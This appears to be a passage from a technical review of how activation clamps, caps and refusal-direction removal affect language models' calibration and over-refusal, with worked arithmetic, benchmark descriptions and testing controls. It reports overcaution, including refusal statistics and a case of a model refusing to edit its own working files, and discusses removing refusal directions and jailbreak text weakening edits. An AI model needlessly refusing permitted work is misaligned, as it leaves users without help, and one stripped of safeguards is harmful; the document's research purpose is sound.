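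This partly explains why the changes in *SteeringSafety* are smaller than the losses in reasoning models. Part of the gap comes from the units, because entanglement is measured in percentage points, while the reasoning-model losses are relative to the original score. A fall of 2 points from a score of 40% is a relative loss of 5%, which is at the bottom of the range reported for reasoning models.

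The length of the answer could account for much of the rest. Suppose an edit adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step of a solution, and the model never recovers from one. A one-step answer would lose 0.1% of its accuracy, a 50-step solution about 5% and a 350-step solution about 30%. Real models correct some of their mistakes, so these figures only illustrate how an effect too small to notice in one token could matter over a long solution.

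Other differences could also contribute. The filter had removed the most disruptive edits from the main *SteeringSafety* results, and training a model to reason may tie its judgements about requests more closely to its general problem-solving. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the same deletion to one reasoning model and asking it the same questions twice, once for an immediate answer letter and once for an answer after a full chain of thought. If only the second score fell, the length of the reasoning would be the likely cause.

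## Effects on calibration and expressed confidence

A model's confidence can change without affecting its accuracy score, which matters to anyone who uses that confidence to decide which answers to check. There seem to be no direct measurements of how safety clamps and caps affect calibration. The closest evidence comes from models with their refusal direction removed and from edits meant to change confidence.

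### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration sorts answers into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

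| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 95% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 19 | 9.5 |

The ECE is 12.5 points, which equals the difference between the average confidence (83.5%) and the overall accuracy (71%) because no bin is underconfident. If some bins were underconfident, gaps of opposite sign would partly cancel in those averages but not in the ECE, so the ECE is never smaller than that difference.

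A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always reports 20% confidence has an ECE of 0. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.16. A model that reported 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one would have a Brier score of 0.

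### Four kinds of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to four things. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, such as the answer letters of a multiple-choice question. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Hedging is the use of words such as "may" or "uncertain" to express doubt. Consistency is how often the model makes the same decision across repeated random samples from the same prompt.

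A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can give very different estimates of how well calibrated it is. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three models on mathematics problems and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68 to 75 points for token probabilities but 15 to 36 for stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a lower ECE for token probabilities, at 3 to 11 points, than for stated confidence, at 16 to 27. The second study first rescaled the token probabilities to match the models' accuracy, which probably explains much of the difference.

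The internal representations of correctness and stated confidence also differ. Miao and Ungar trained one linear probe to predict whether a model would answer correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The researchers also asked Mistral-7B how likely it was to answer TruthfulQA questions correctly, without having it answer them. When they added a multiple of a confidence direction to its activations, its average reply ranged from 24% to 93%, depending on the multiple's sign and size.

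### Changing confidence without changing the answer

The answers' probabilities depend only on the gaps between their scores. If answer A's score is 1.39 higher than answer B's, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of A.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Odds | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1.39 | 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Edit doubles the gap | 2.77 | 0 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Edit halves the gap | 0.69 | 0 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

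The model picks A in every row, so its accuracy doesn't change. If it is right on 80% of such questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) on them is 0 before the edit. Doubling the gap between the scores raises the ECE to 14 points, and halving the gap raises it to 13. An edit that multiplied every gap by the same factor would be easy to repair by dividing all the scores by that factor.

Projection-out can widen the gaps between word scores through the final normalisation. Capping the length of the whole last activation has no effect, because normalisation removes length anyway, but changing one part relative to the rest does. Suppose the last activation has a part of length 3 that determines the word scores and a perpendicular part of length 4 that the output weights ignore, giving a total length of 5. Deleting the ignored part reduces the total length to 3, so the useful part is 5/3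 as large after normalisation as it was before the deletion. Every gap grows by the same factor, and a probability of 80% becomes 91%. Clamping the ignored part to 8 instead raises the total length to about 8.5, which shrinks the original gaps by 41% and lowers the 80% to 69%.

Models seem to regulate their own confidence through the normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in the last layer that write mostly to directions with almost no direct effect on the output scores. Their effect on the normalisation changes how spread out the probabilities are, with minimal effect on which word is most likely. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same neurons before and after a model's post-training, so chat models probably have them too.

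Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, came close to testing what happens when a hard limit blocks this mechanism. They replaced the size-dependent divisor in normalisation with a constant throughout GPT-2 Medium, one block at a time, and fine-tuned the model. Its prediction loss ended at 2.76, slightly below the original 2.81, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.9 to 3.4 points and its predictions became more concentrated. (The paper prints the original ECE as 0.0019, or 0.19 points, but the confidence interval beside it runs from 1.8 to 2.0, which suggests 1.9 is correct.) Holding any of the three main confidence neurons at its average output raised the loss in the original model and had no effect in the edited one, as the mechanism predicts. Fine-tuning without the edit also weakened these neurons, so fine-tuning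 itself may account for part of the rise in ECE.

Safety edits usually change activations well before the last layer, and this arithmetic doesn't account for how later layers process that change. It is unknown how much a typical safety direction affects the final gaps.

### Fafuła's stock-market experiment

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) is the most detailed study of confidence after the removal of a refusal direction. It tests the claim that this edit affects only refusal. Fafuła compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with versions that lacked their refusal direction. Each model read the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript, then predicted whether a stock on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall. It also gave a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short argument against its own decision. The four models made 21,600 decisions in total, covering 60 stocks over 18 weeks with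 five samples per prompt.

The table gives the change from each original model to its edited version, with 95% intervals in brackets for the first two rows.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Mean stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
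| Concessions ("although", "despite") per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |

In all four models, the five samples agreed on 91–95% of prompts, so consistency hardly changed. The edited Gemma stated slightly lower confidence but used fewer words of doubt. The three measures therefore support different conclusions about how the edit affected its confidence.

The controls are good. Prompts and serving software were identical, and the original models never refused in any of their 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Every reply was in the required format, and Qwen's results on other instruction-following checks were the same before and after the edit. After finding that the edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, Fafuła discarded that run and collected all the data again. The extra optimism also appeared in weeks when the market fell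 (+9.0 points for Gemma and +10.3 for Qwen), so it wasn't simply a response to a rising market.

Fafuła preregistered three predictions, and only the one about optimism was confirmed as planned. The second was that the edit would reduce the share of decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but these made up at most 0.2% of decisions in every model, which left almost nothing to reduce. With a threshold of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, Gemma's share rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of the prediction. The third prediction concerned words of doubt, but Fafuła finalized the word list only after the run, so that result is exploratory. It also depends on which words are included, since counting concessions as doubt turns Gemma's decrease into an increase.

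Both edited models came from the same outside developer, which has not fully published its procedure. The edit is in the weights, so it can't be switched off for a single conversation, and it may not have the same effect as projecting out the refusal direction at run time. The experiment covers only one task, in Polish, with the model playing a fund's research director. It is good evidence that removing a refusal direction can change expressed confidence where no refusal is involved, but we can't use it to predict whether another model's confidence would rise or fall.

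Fafuła doesn't explain why the two models changed in opposite ways, but another study suggests how refusal and doubt could be connected. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for declining harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions beyond the model's knowledge. In Qwen3-4B, the harmful-request and missing-knowledge directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 at the layers where steering worked best, but subtracting the harmful-request direction still made the model less likely to admit that it didn't know something. When asked who played a nonexistent character, the unedited model failed to recall her, while the steered model named a made-up actress. Random directions had no such effect. The study used soft steering, not hard limits, and its main results come from one small model.

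### When a shift in confidence is an error

A change in confidence is a calibration error only if accuracy doesn't change to match. If a model's average confidence rises from 70% to 80% while its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the higher confidence is an improvement.

Fafuła found that none of the models predicted the market better than a coin flip. If each model is right half the time whatever confidence it states, its ECE is the average distance between its stated confidence and 0.5. Qwen almost never stated a confidence as low as 0.60, so its 0.109 rise in confidence would add about 11 points to an ECE that was already above 10. Gemma's 0.008 fall would lower its ECE by slightly less than one point.

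These inferences are rough because 18 weeks is too short a period to measure accuracy well. If all the stocks moved together, the standard error of a model's accuracy would be about 12 points, which is larger than the change in Qwen's confidence. The edited models also bet on rises more often, so their accuracy would improve in a rising market and worsen in a falling one. The prompt asked separately for the probability of being wrong, and those replies were unusable, so the models' stated "confidence" may not be a probability of being right. A task at which the models have no skill can reveal overconfidence, but it can't show whether a model is more confident on the questions it gets right, which is most of what makes confidence useful.

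O'Brien and colleagues tested their clamped model on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions, not how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Their strongest clamp lowered accuracy by 11 points, but the same drop could occur with or without a change in calibration. If the model's average confidence matched its accuracy before the clamp and then stayed the same, the model would have become overconfident by 11 points, but if confidence fell as much as accuracy, average calibration would be unchanged.

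When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, they can raise their scores by evading questions, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that an established steering method raised the share of truthful answers from Llama 2 7B, but 31% of all the steered model's answers were refusals.

### The few direct measurements

The closest result for a clamp comes from *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026), in which Patel, Chen and colleagues set 55 SAE features to zero in Llama 3.1 8B. These features were more active both when the model was uncertain and when it was wrong. Accuracy on held-out MMLU questions rose slightly, from 61.9% to 63.0%. The average entropy of the answer probabilities, which is 0 when one option has all the probability, fell from 0.824 to 0.205. Zeroing random active features barely changed either figure.

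The paper doesn't report expected calibration error (ECE), but its entropy and accuracy figures set a minimum. The probability outside the top option can't exceed the entropy divided by 1.39, so after the edit it averaged at most 15%. The model's average confidence was therefore at least 85%, and with 63% accuracy its ECE must have been at least 22 points. Before the edit, the entropy was compatible with an average confidence of 62%, so the model could have been well calibrated. MMLU accuracy rose slightly after the edit, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

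Patel and colleagues chose these features partly because removing them lowered entropy, so a typical safety clamp may not have the same effect. When they chose features by entropy alone, entropy fell by almost the same amount but accuracy dropped by 10.8 points, a loss that could not be detected from the model's confidence.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) directly for both a hard and a soft edit. They let a model answer, then edited ten of its components only while it stated its confidence, so the edits couldn't change the answers. The hard edit replaced each component's output with a fixed average, and the soft edit subtracted a multiple of an overconfidence direction. The results below are for PopQA, a set of factual questions, with the soft edit at the strength that gave the best Brier score.

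| Model and edit | ECE (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, unedited | 57.0 | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed average | 1.8 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, soft steering | 6.3 | 0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, unedited | 49.2 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fixed average | 29.5 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, soft steering | 11.1 | 0.130 |

For Llama, the fixed average had the lower ECE but the worse Brier score. This would be expected if the hard edit made the model state nearly the same low number every time. A model with 20% accuracy that always stated 20% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.16, almost exactly the observed value. The hard edit was also less reliable, cutting Llama's ECE by 96.9% on PopQA but only 3.1% on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues attribute the steadier results of soft steering to the fact that it preserves differences between individual questions.

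Soft steering can work even better when its strength varies by question. Miao and Ungar predicted each question's accuracy from the model's activations, then steered the stated confidence towards that prediction. The ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that steering towards correct answers instead improved both accuracy and calibration on three models.

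All of these edits target confidence or correctness. They show that editing a model's internals can change its calibration, but they don't show how much an edit against harmful behaviour would disturb it. Even an edit aimed only at confidence can reduce accuracy. When Miao and Ungar had models solve a problem and rate their confidence in the same reply, accuracy fell further the more they changed the stated confidence. They avoided this by asking for the rating in a separate run.

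## Effects on refusals of harmless requests

A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", perhaps because of the word "kill". Edits that push a model towards refusing dangerous requests often have this side effect. For example, the strongest clamp on Phi-3 Mini raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 68%. How much such an increase affects users depends on how often they send prompts like those in the test.

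### How XSTest and OR-Bench work

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and private details of fictional characters. They also made 200 unsafe prompts by slightly changing the safe ones, for example by asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

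Annotators sorted the responses into three groups. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, even an inaccurate one. Full refusal includes replies that only suggest an alternative. Partial refusal mixes the two, such as when a model warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time.

Refusal rates depend heavily on how responses are classified. For Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt, the annotators counted 38% full and 21.6% partial refusals, about 60% in total. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" gave 48%, and classification by GPT-4 gave 36%. The phrase search wrongly counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal. All three methods ranked the five tested setups in the same order, so the rates are more reliable for comparing models than as absolute figures.

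Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write *OR-Bench*, a set of 80,000 safe prompts that sound harmful, plus 600 harmful ones for contrast. One model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into five safe ones that still sound harmful. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they flagged one as unsafe, another model answered it, and the prompt stayed in the set only if the answer was safe. A subset called Hard-1K contains about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

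### Why test rates overstate refusals in ordinary use

Both tests consist of prompts chosen to provoke refusals. Cui and colleagues note that models refuse very few natural prompts sampled at random from standard datasets. Hard-1K consists of prompts that models had already refused, and Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of them, compared with 73% of the full set.

Llama 3 8B's measured refusal rates vary widely. It refused 69% of Hard-1K prompts in Cui and colleagues' experiments. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports rates of 11% on OR-Bench, 4% on XSTest and 3% on BOLD, a set of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

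Some of the prompts labelled harmless may be harmful. In Cui and colleagues' worked example, 1.8% of the prompts that pass their safety check are mislabelled. At that rate, the full set would contain about 1,400 harmful prompts, more than the total number of prompts in Hard-1K. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so Hard-1K probably contains a higher proportion of them than the full set does. A model is right to refuse these prompts.

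Intervention rates also vary widely in a recent commercial system, Claude Fable 5, whose safety filters hand some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which over 95% of sessions involved no handover. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, handovers occurred on roughly 8% of tasks in one general benchmark, while another tester reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These filters don't edit activations, and some of the interventions may have been justified, but the figures show that the rate on sensitive questions is a poor guide to the rate in everyday use.

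### Newer tests

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still uses XSTest and OR-Bench, averaging the two and counting both direct and indirect refusals. But XSTest has become easy for many models, and it may not measure the same thing as newer tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates its own borderline questions, found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between its over-refusal scores and those from XSTest. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on its safety questions but answered only 78–84% of the harmless ones. Questions about hate and discrimination drew the most refusals, at 16% on average, and those about unethical behaviour the fewest, at 2.5%.

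Other new tests cover a single field. *BioTIER* (2026) measures how often models refuse harmless biology prompts and how often they answer harmful ones. It follows an earlier test, FORTRESS, which pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 frontier models on biological research prompts and argues that refusal rates alone misrank them. It also reports Youden's J, the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

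*SteerBench-Work* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which must decide whether to take an action or hold back. The agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. About half of the paper's 106 cases target over-refusal, so the 28.1% isn't an estimate for everyday work either. Ordinary instructions are better for estimating that rate. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses harmless requests from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and separates full refusals, partial refusals, and answers that comply but don't help.

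### Harmful and harmless prompts overlap

Röttger and colleagues blame over-refusal on models' excessive sensitivity to particular words. Evidence from models' internal activations fits this explanation. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looked at harmless wording that often accompanies harmful requests in safety training, and found that refused harmless prompts had activations closer to this wording than accepted ones did. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a feature for sexual content had the most influence on whether a model refused a prompt about hugging.

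Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along some direction exceeds 3. The component is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group of requests, and its mean is 0 for ordinary harmless requests, 2 for borderline harmless ones and 4 for harmful ones. The table shows the effect of an edit that adds a constant to every component.

| Amount added | Harmful refused | Borderline harmless refused | Ordinary harmless refused |
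|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Adding 1 blocks many more harmful requests, but also a third of the borderline ones. Going from 1 to 2 blocks only 2 percentage points more of the harmful requests, but 34 points more of the borderline ones and 14 points more of the ordinary ones. Because the groups overlap, no amount separates them.

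Addition has the same effect here as lowering the model's threshold. A clamp can do worse, because it also removes evidence. Suppose the decision depends instead on the sum of two independent signals, each averaging 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is set so that the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, it also refuses 6% of harmless ones. If a clamp fixes the first signal, only the second still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests then refuses 24% of harmless ones.

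The Phi-3 Mini results are consistent with this. Under the same normal model, lowering the threshold until Phi-3 Mini refused 96% of unsafe prompts would have raised refusals of safe prompts to about 49%, whereas the clamp raised them to 68%. Other explanations are possible, since the clamp also damaged Phi-3 Mini's general ability.

Extra safety increases refusals of harmless requests more in some models than in others. Cui and colleagues gave several models a system prompt telling them to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and only 10 on harmless ones. One way to limit refusals of harmless prompts is to set a maximum rate in advance. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the smallest steering strength that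 reaches 90% refusal of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a chosen level. If harmful and harmless prompts overlap enough, no strength will meet both conditions.

Cui and colleagues found that, across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89), as would be expected if models differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing. Al Hasan and Biswas, however, found almost no correlation (−0.03) in 21 open models between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. The results probably differ partly because Cui and colleagues measured whether a model refused harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted only unsafe answers as failures. But models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, so one model can do better than another on both measures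 even if each faces a trade-off between them. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% and still gave unsafe answers to 12%.

### Base rates and the weight of each error

Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in most services, so a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. If a limit on activations raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points for harmful requests and by one point for harmless ones, it stops 300 more harmful requests but also blocks 9,990 more harmless ones, about 33 for each harmful request stopped.

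The ratio depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. It falls to 3.3 if the share is 1% and rises to 333 if the share is 0.01%. XSTest is also too small to detect a change of one percentage point in the refusal rate, which is the size that matters here. It has 250 safe prompts, so one point is only 2.5 prompts, and if the true refusal rate is 5%, the standard error is 1.4 points.

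An obvious objection is that refusing a harmless request is much less bad than answering a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues say that over-refusal makes a model less helpful but doesn't obviously cause harm itself, and they think some of it is worth tolerating if the model becomes significantly safer. In the example, the edit is worthwhile if the average harmful answer it prevents would have done more than 33 times as much damage as the average needless refusal. Help with a serious violent crime would easily do that much damage, but an offensive joke probably wouldn't.

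However, the 300 stopped requests may not be typical of harmful requests. Models already refuse many of the most blatant ones, so the extra refusals could be mostly of milder or more ambiguous requests, and some of those users will rephrase the request or find the answer elsewhere. But preventing one catastrophe could outweigh inconveniencing any number of programmers. An operator who expects requests that could lead to a catastrophe has good reason to accept more over-refusal, at least on the topics where they could arise.

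Needless refusals also vary in how much harm they do. A programmer can reword a refused question about Python, but refusing a question about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries, such as the one in OR-Bench, could leave someone without important information. Needless refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The related Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

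### Using the same edits to reduce over-refusal

Projection-out can also make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found one direction for refusing harmful requests and another for refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. The two overlapped so much that deleting the second made Llama 2 7B answer 46% of harmful requests, up from 2%. The researchers therefore made the second direction perpendicular to the first before deleting it. The table gives percentages before and after this edit for harmless prompts from Hard-1K and 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test.

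| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 39.1 → 25.8 | 5 → 5 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 → 52.4 | 4 → 6 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.2 → 34.4 | 3 → 5 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.5 → 73.3 | 2 → 4 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.3 → 69.5 | 5 → 5 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

All five models refused fewer harmless requests, with little loss of ability. Together they answered 25 of 500 harmful requests, up from 19, a difference that could be chance. The benefit was less consistent on prompts from other sources. On the harder XSTest prompts, Llama 2 7B's refusal rate fell from 86% to 58%, but Gemma's fell only from 44% to 42%.

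Wang and colleagues also classed answers to harmless prompts by their opening phrases, which makes some answers seem more helpful than they are. With a weaker form of the perpendicular adjustment, Llama 2 7B said it was happy to help someone cut the heads off fish they were cooking, then warned that this could harm the fish's health and suggested filleting them instead. This answer would count as compliance under their scoring, but it looks more like a refusal under Röttger and colleagues' rules.

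Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, retested the method, along with four forms of addition, on four newer models. It again reduced over-refusal and changed MMLU and GSM8K scores by at most 4 points. The change in the share of safe responses to plainly harmful requests ranged from −3 to +5 points. But when jailbreak text preceded the same requests, the share of safe responses fell by 9 to 25 points (from 55% to 30% in Llama 3.1 8B). They found that jailbreak text moves the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones, so an edit that encourages the model to answer harmless prompts also encourages it to answer disguised harmful ones. The original claim that the edit is surgical therefore holds only for undisguised requests.

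In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, Deng, Nie and colleagues (2025) added the direction of one SAE feature at a time to the activations and scored its effect on harmful answers and over-refusal. Features that triggered refusals concerned politics, blame and other negative or sensitive topics. The features that encouraged safe answers were mostly about sentence structure. They report that using one of these reduced over-refusal while maintaining safety and general ability, and worked better than earlier methods based on ordinary directions. It isn't clear why a feature for sentence structure should have this effect, so it is hard to predict whether the benefit would hold in other models or under attack.

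*EmoRSS* (2026) steers SAE features to reduce refusals that emotional wording provokes. This didn't change the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered, but it raised the share from 0.52% to 2.08% in Qwen3-8B. Steering on features or goals unrelated to safety can also weaken refusals, as *Steering Externalities* (2026) found with steering learned from harmless data.

### Over-refusal is different from lost ability

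If a model's answers get worse but it doesn't refuse more often, over-refusal tests will miss the decline. XSTest counts a wrong answer as full compliance, so a model that answered every safe prompt with nonsense could get a perfect score. The Alpaca test's "compliant but unhelpful" label catches some of these failures.

In Wang and colleagues' comparisons, over-refusal sometimes changed with little effect on ability and sometimes changed along with it. Their edit cut Llama 2 7B's refusals on Hard-1K by 51 points and its MMLU score by 0.4. With an earlier method, SCAN, the same model answered 92% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 85% under their edit, but scored only 40.5% on MMLU, compared with 47.6% for the unedited model. They took SCAN's figures from its own paper, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap in MMLU scores. Adding Llama 2's safety prompt to Llama 3 8B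 raised refusals on Hard-1K from 73% to 99% and barely affected MMLU, but it lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by 8 points.

Refusals can also look like incompetence. In preliminary tests for *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted code and refused to edit them. Those runs made no progress, and from the score alone, the model would have seemed unable to do the work. To prevent this, the researchers added a general instruction to every model's prompt. Refusals can even raise a score. When Wang and colleagues pushed Llama 2 7B towards refusing, its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to 64.6 as its performance on other tests got worse.

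If a model can still answer a harmless request but refuses, a clearer prompt, a weaker push towards refusal or different safety training may fix this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on the reasons for refusing without the refusal statement, which reduced false refusals with no consistent rise in harmful answers. These remedies would not help a clamped model that attempts a mathematics problem and gets it wrong. The operator would need an edit that interferes less with the model's computation, even if the refusal rate is already what the operator wants.

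## How to measure the damage

Many results on hard limits are difficult to interpret because of how researchers tested them. Some teams chose their settings using the same benchmarks they reported, some compared edits that reduced harm by different amounts, and many used too few questions to detect a loss of two or three points. Avoiding these problems mostly takes more runs and a few decisions made in advance.

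### Four controls

Every score needs a baseline from the unedited model, on the same prompts and with the same software, sampling settings and length limit. A published score can't replace this baseline. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the server groups requests differently, because rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. This happens even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and should give the same answer every time.

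The team can measure this noise with an edit that leaves the activations unchanged, such as a cap set so far out that the component never reaches it. All the extra code still runs. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which supposedly lossless changes shifted the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. If the idle cap changes the outcome on 4% of questions and the real cap on 5%, most of the real cap's changes are probably noise. Without the idle cap, the team would attribute all of them to the limit.

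Any disturbance might do some damage, whatever its direction. To measure that damage, researchers can compute the correction that the real limit would make at each token and apply a correction of the same length along a random direction. Capping the activation's component along the random direction at the same threshold isn't a fair control, because that component might almost never pass the threshold. The random correction leaves the original component unchanged, so a limit on several layers may need a new correction at each one, and the total size of the corrections needs checking too. A single random direction could be unusually mild or harmful, so trying ten or more is safer.

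Random directions tend to have little effect, so comparing an edit with them is a weak test. A stronger test uses a control made in the same way as the edit, but from material unrelated to safety. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained small add-ons for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on text about an AI's values, and matching ones on text about careful everyday work. For the kind of add-on that steers activations at every layer, the values version lowered accuracy at calling software tools by 28 to 30 points and the careful-work version by 33, so the loss evidently had little to do with values. The careful-work version also weakened the model's defences against simple jailbreaks. Controls can have side effects too, which is another reason to compare both versions with the unedited model.

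Comparing the edit with a plain safety prompt shows whether the edit is worth making. Lowet and Kurzeja told the model to refuse dangerous requests and help fully with everything else. This worked about as well as their add-ons against simple attacks, and lowered scores by at most 1.4 points on any of four ability tests. But when they inserted tens of thousands of tokens from a book between the prompt and the attack, the protection faded, and eventually the model did worse than with no safety prompt. A comparison that used only short inputs would have overstated the prompt's protection.

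### Separate prompts for choosing and reporting

A team has to choose a direction, the layers to edit and a strength, and each choice can overfit to the prompts used to make it. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studied edits that change how often a model proposes harmful tool calls. It used 35 scenarios to find the direction, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. Related scenarios and all their translations stayed in the same group, so the final test could not include a translation of a prompt used to find the direction.

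Splitting the data this way leaves little data for each choice. For one model, the 16 scenarios used to choose the layer produced only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios, so the choice was not much better than a guess. For their refusal-steering baseline, Lowet and Kurzeja instead picked the best of three strengths using the same tests on which they report results. With only three candidates, the bias is probably small.

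Tests of abilities should include some benchmarks that played no part in choosing the settings. Holding back questions from the benchmarks used to choose them isn't enough, because some of Raj's settings preserved a protected set of benchmarks but still damaged other abilities.

### Comparing methods at equal harmlessness

One method can score higher on helpfulness than another only because it is used at a weaker setting. In this invented example, harmlessness is the percentage of harmful requests that the model doesn't help with, and helpfulness is the percentage of ordinary tasks it completes.

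| Strength | A: harmlessness | A: helpfulness | B: harmlessness | B: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| Medium | 80 | 73 | 90 | 71 |
| Strong | 90 | 65 | 95 | 62 |

When both methods reach a harmlessness of 90, B scores higher than A on helpfulness, 71 to 65. At a harmlessness of 80, B leads 75 to 73. At medium strength, A has the higher helpfulness score, 73 to 71, but B is much safer.

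Plotting each method's pairs of scores gives its trade-off curve. If two methods never reach the same harmlessness, a straight line between neighbouring settings gives a reasonable estimate of the scores in between, but not beyond the range tested. One setting *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Here, B's weak setting dominates A's weak and medium settings, and B's medium setting dominates A's strong one, so there is no reason to choose A on these scores, however much one values safety.

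Measured curves for two methods can cross, in which case the better method depends on how much harmlessness the operator needs. Lowet and Kurzeja found that, against attacks spread over several turns, an add-on that changes the weights slightly dominated refusal steering at every strength. An add-on that steers activations was ahead of refusal steering only at its higher strengths, where it also caused more over-refusal.

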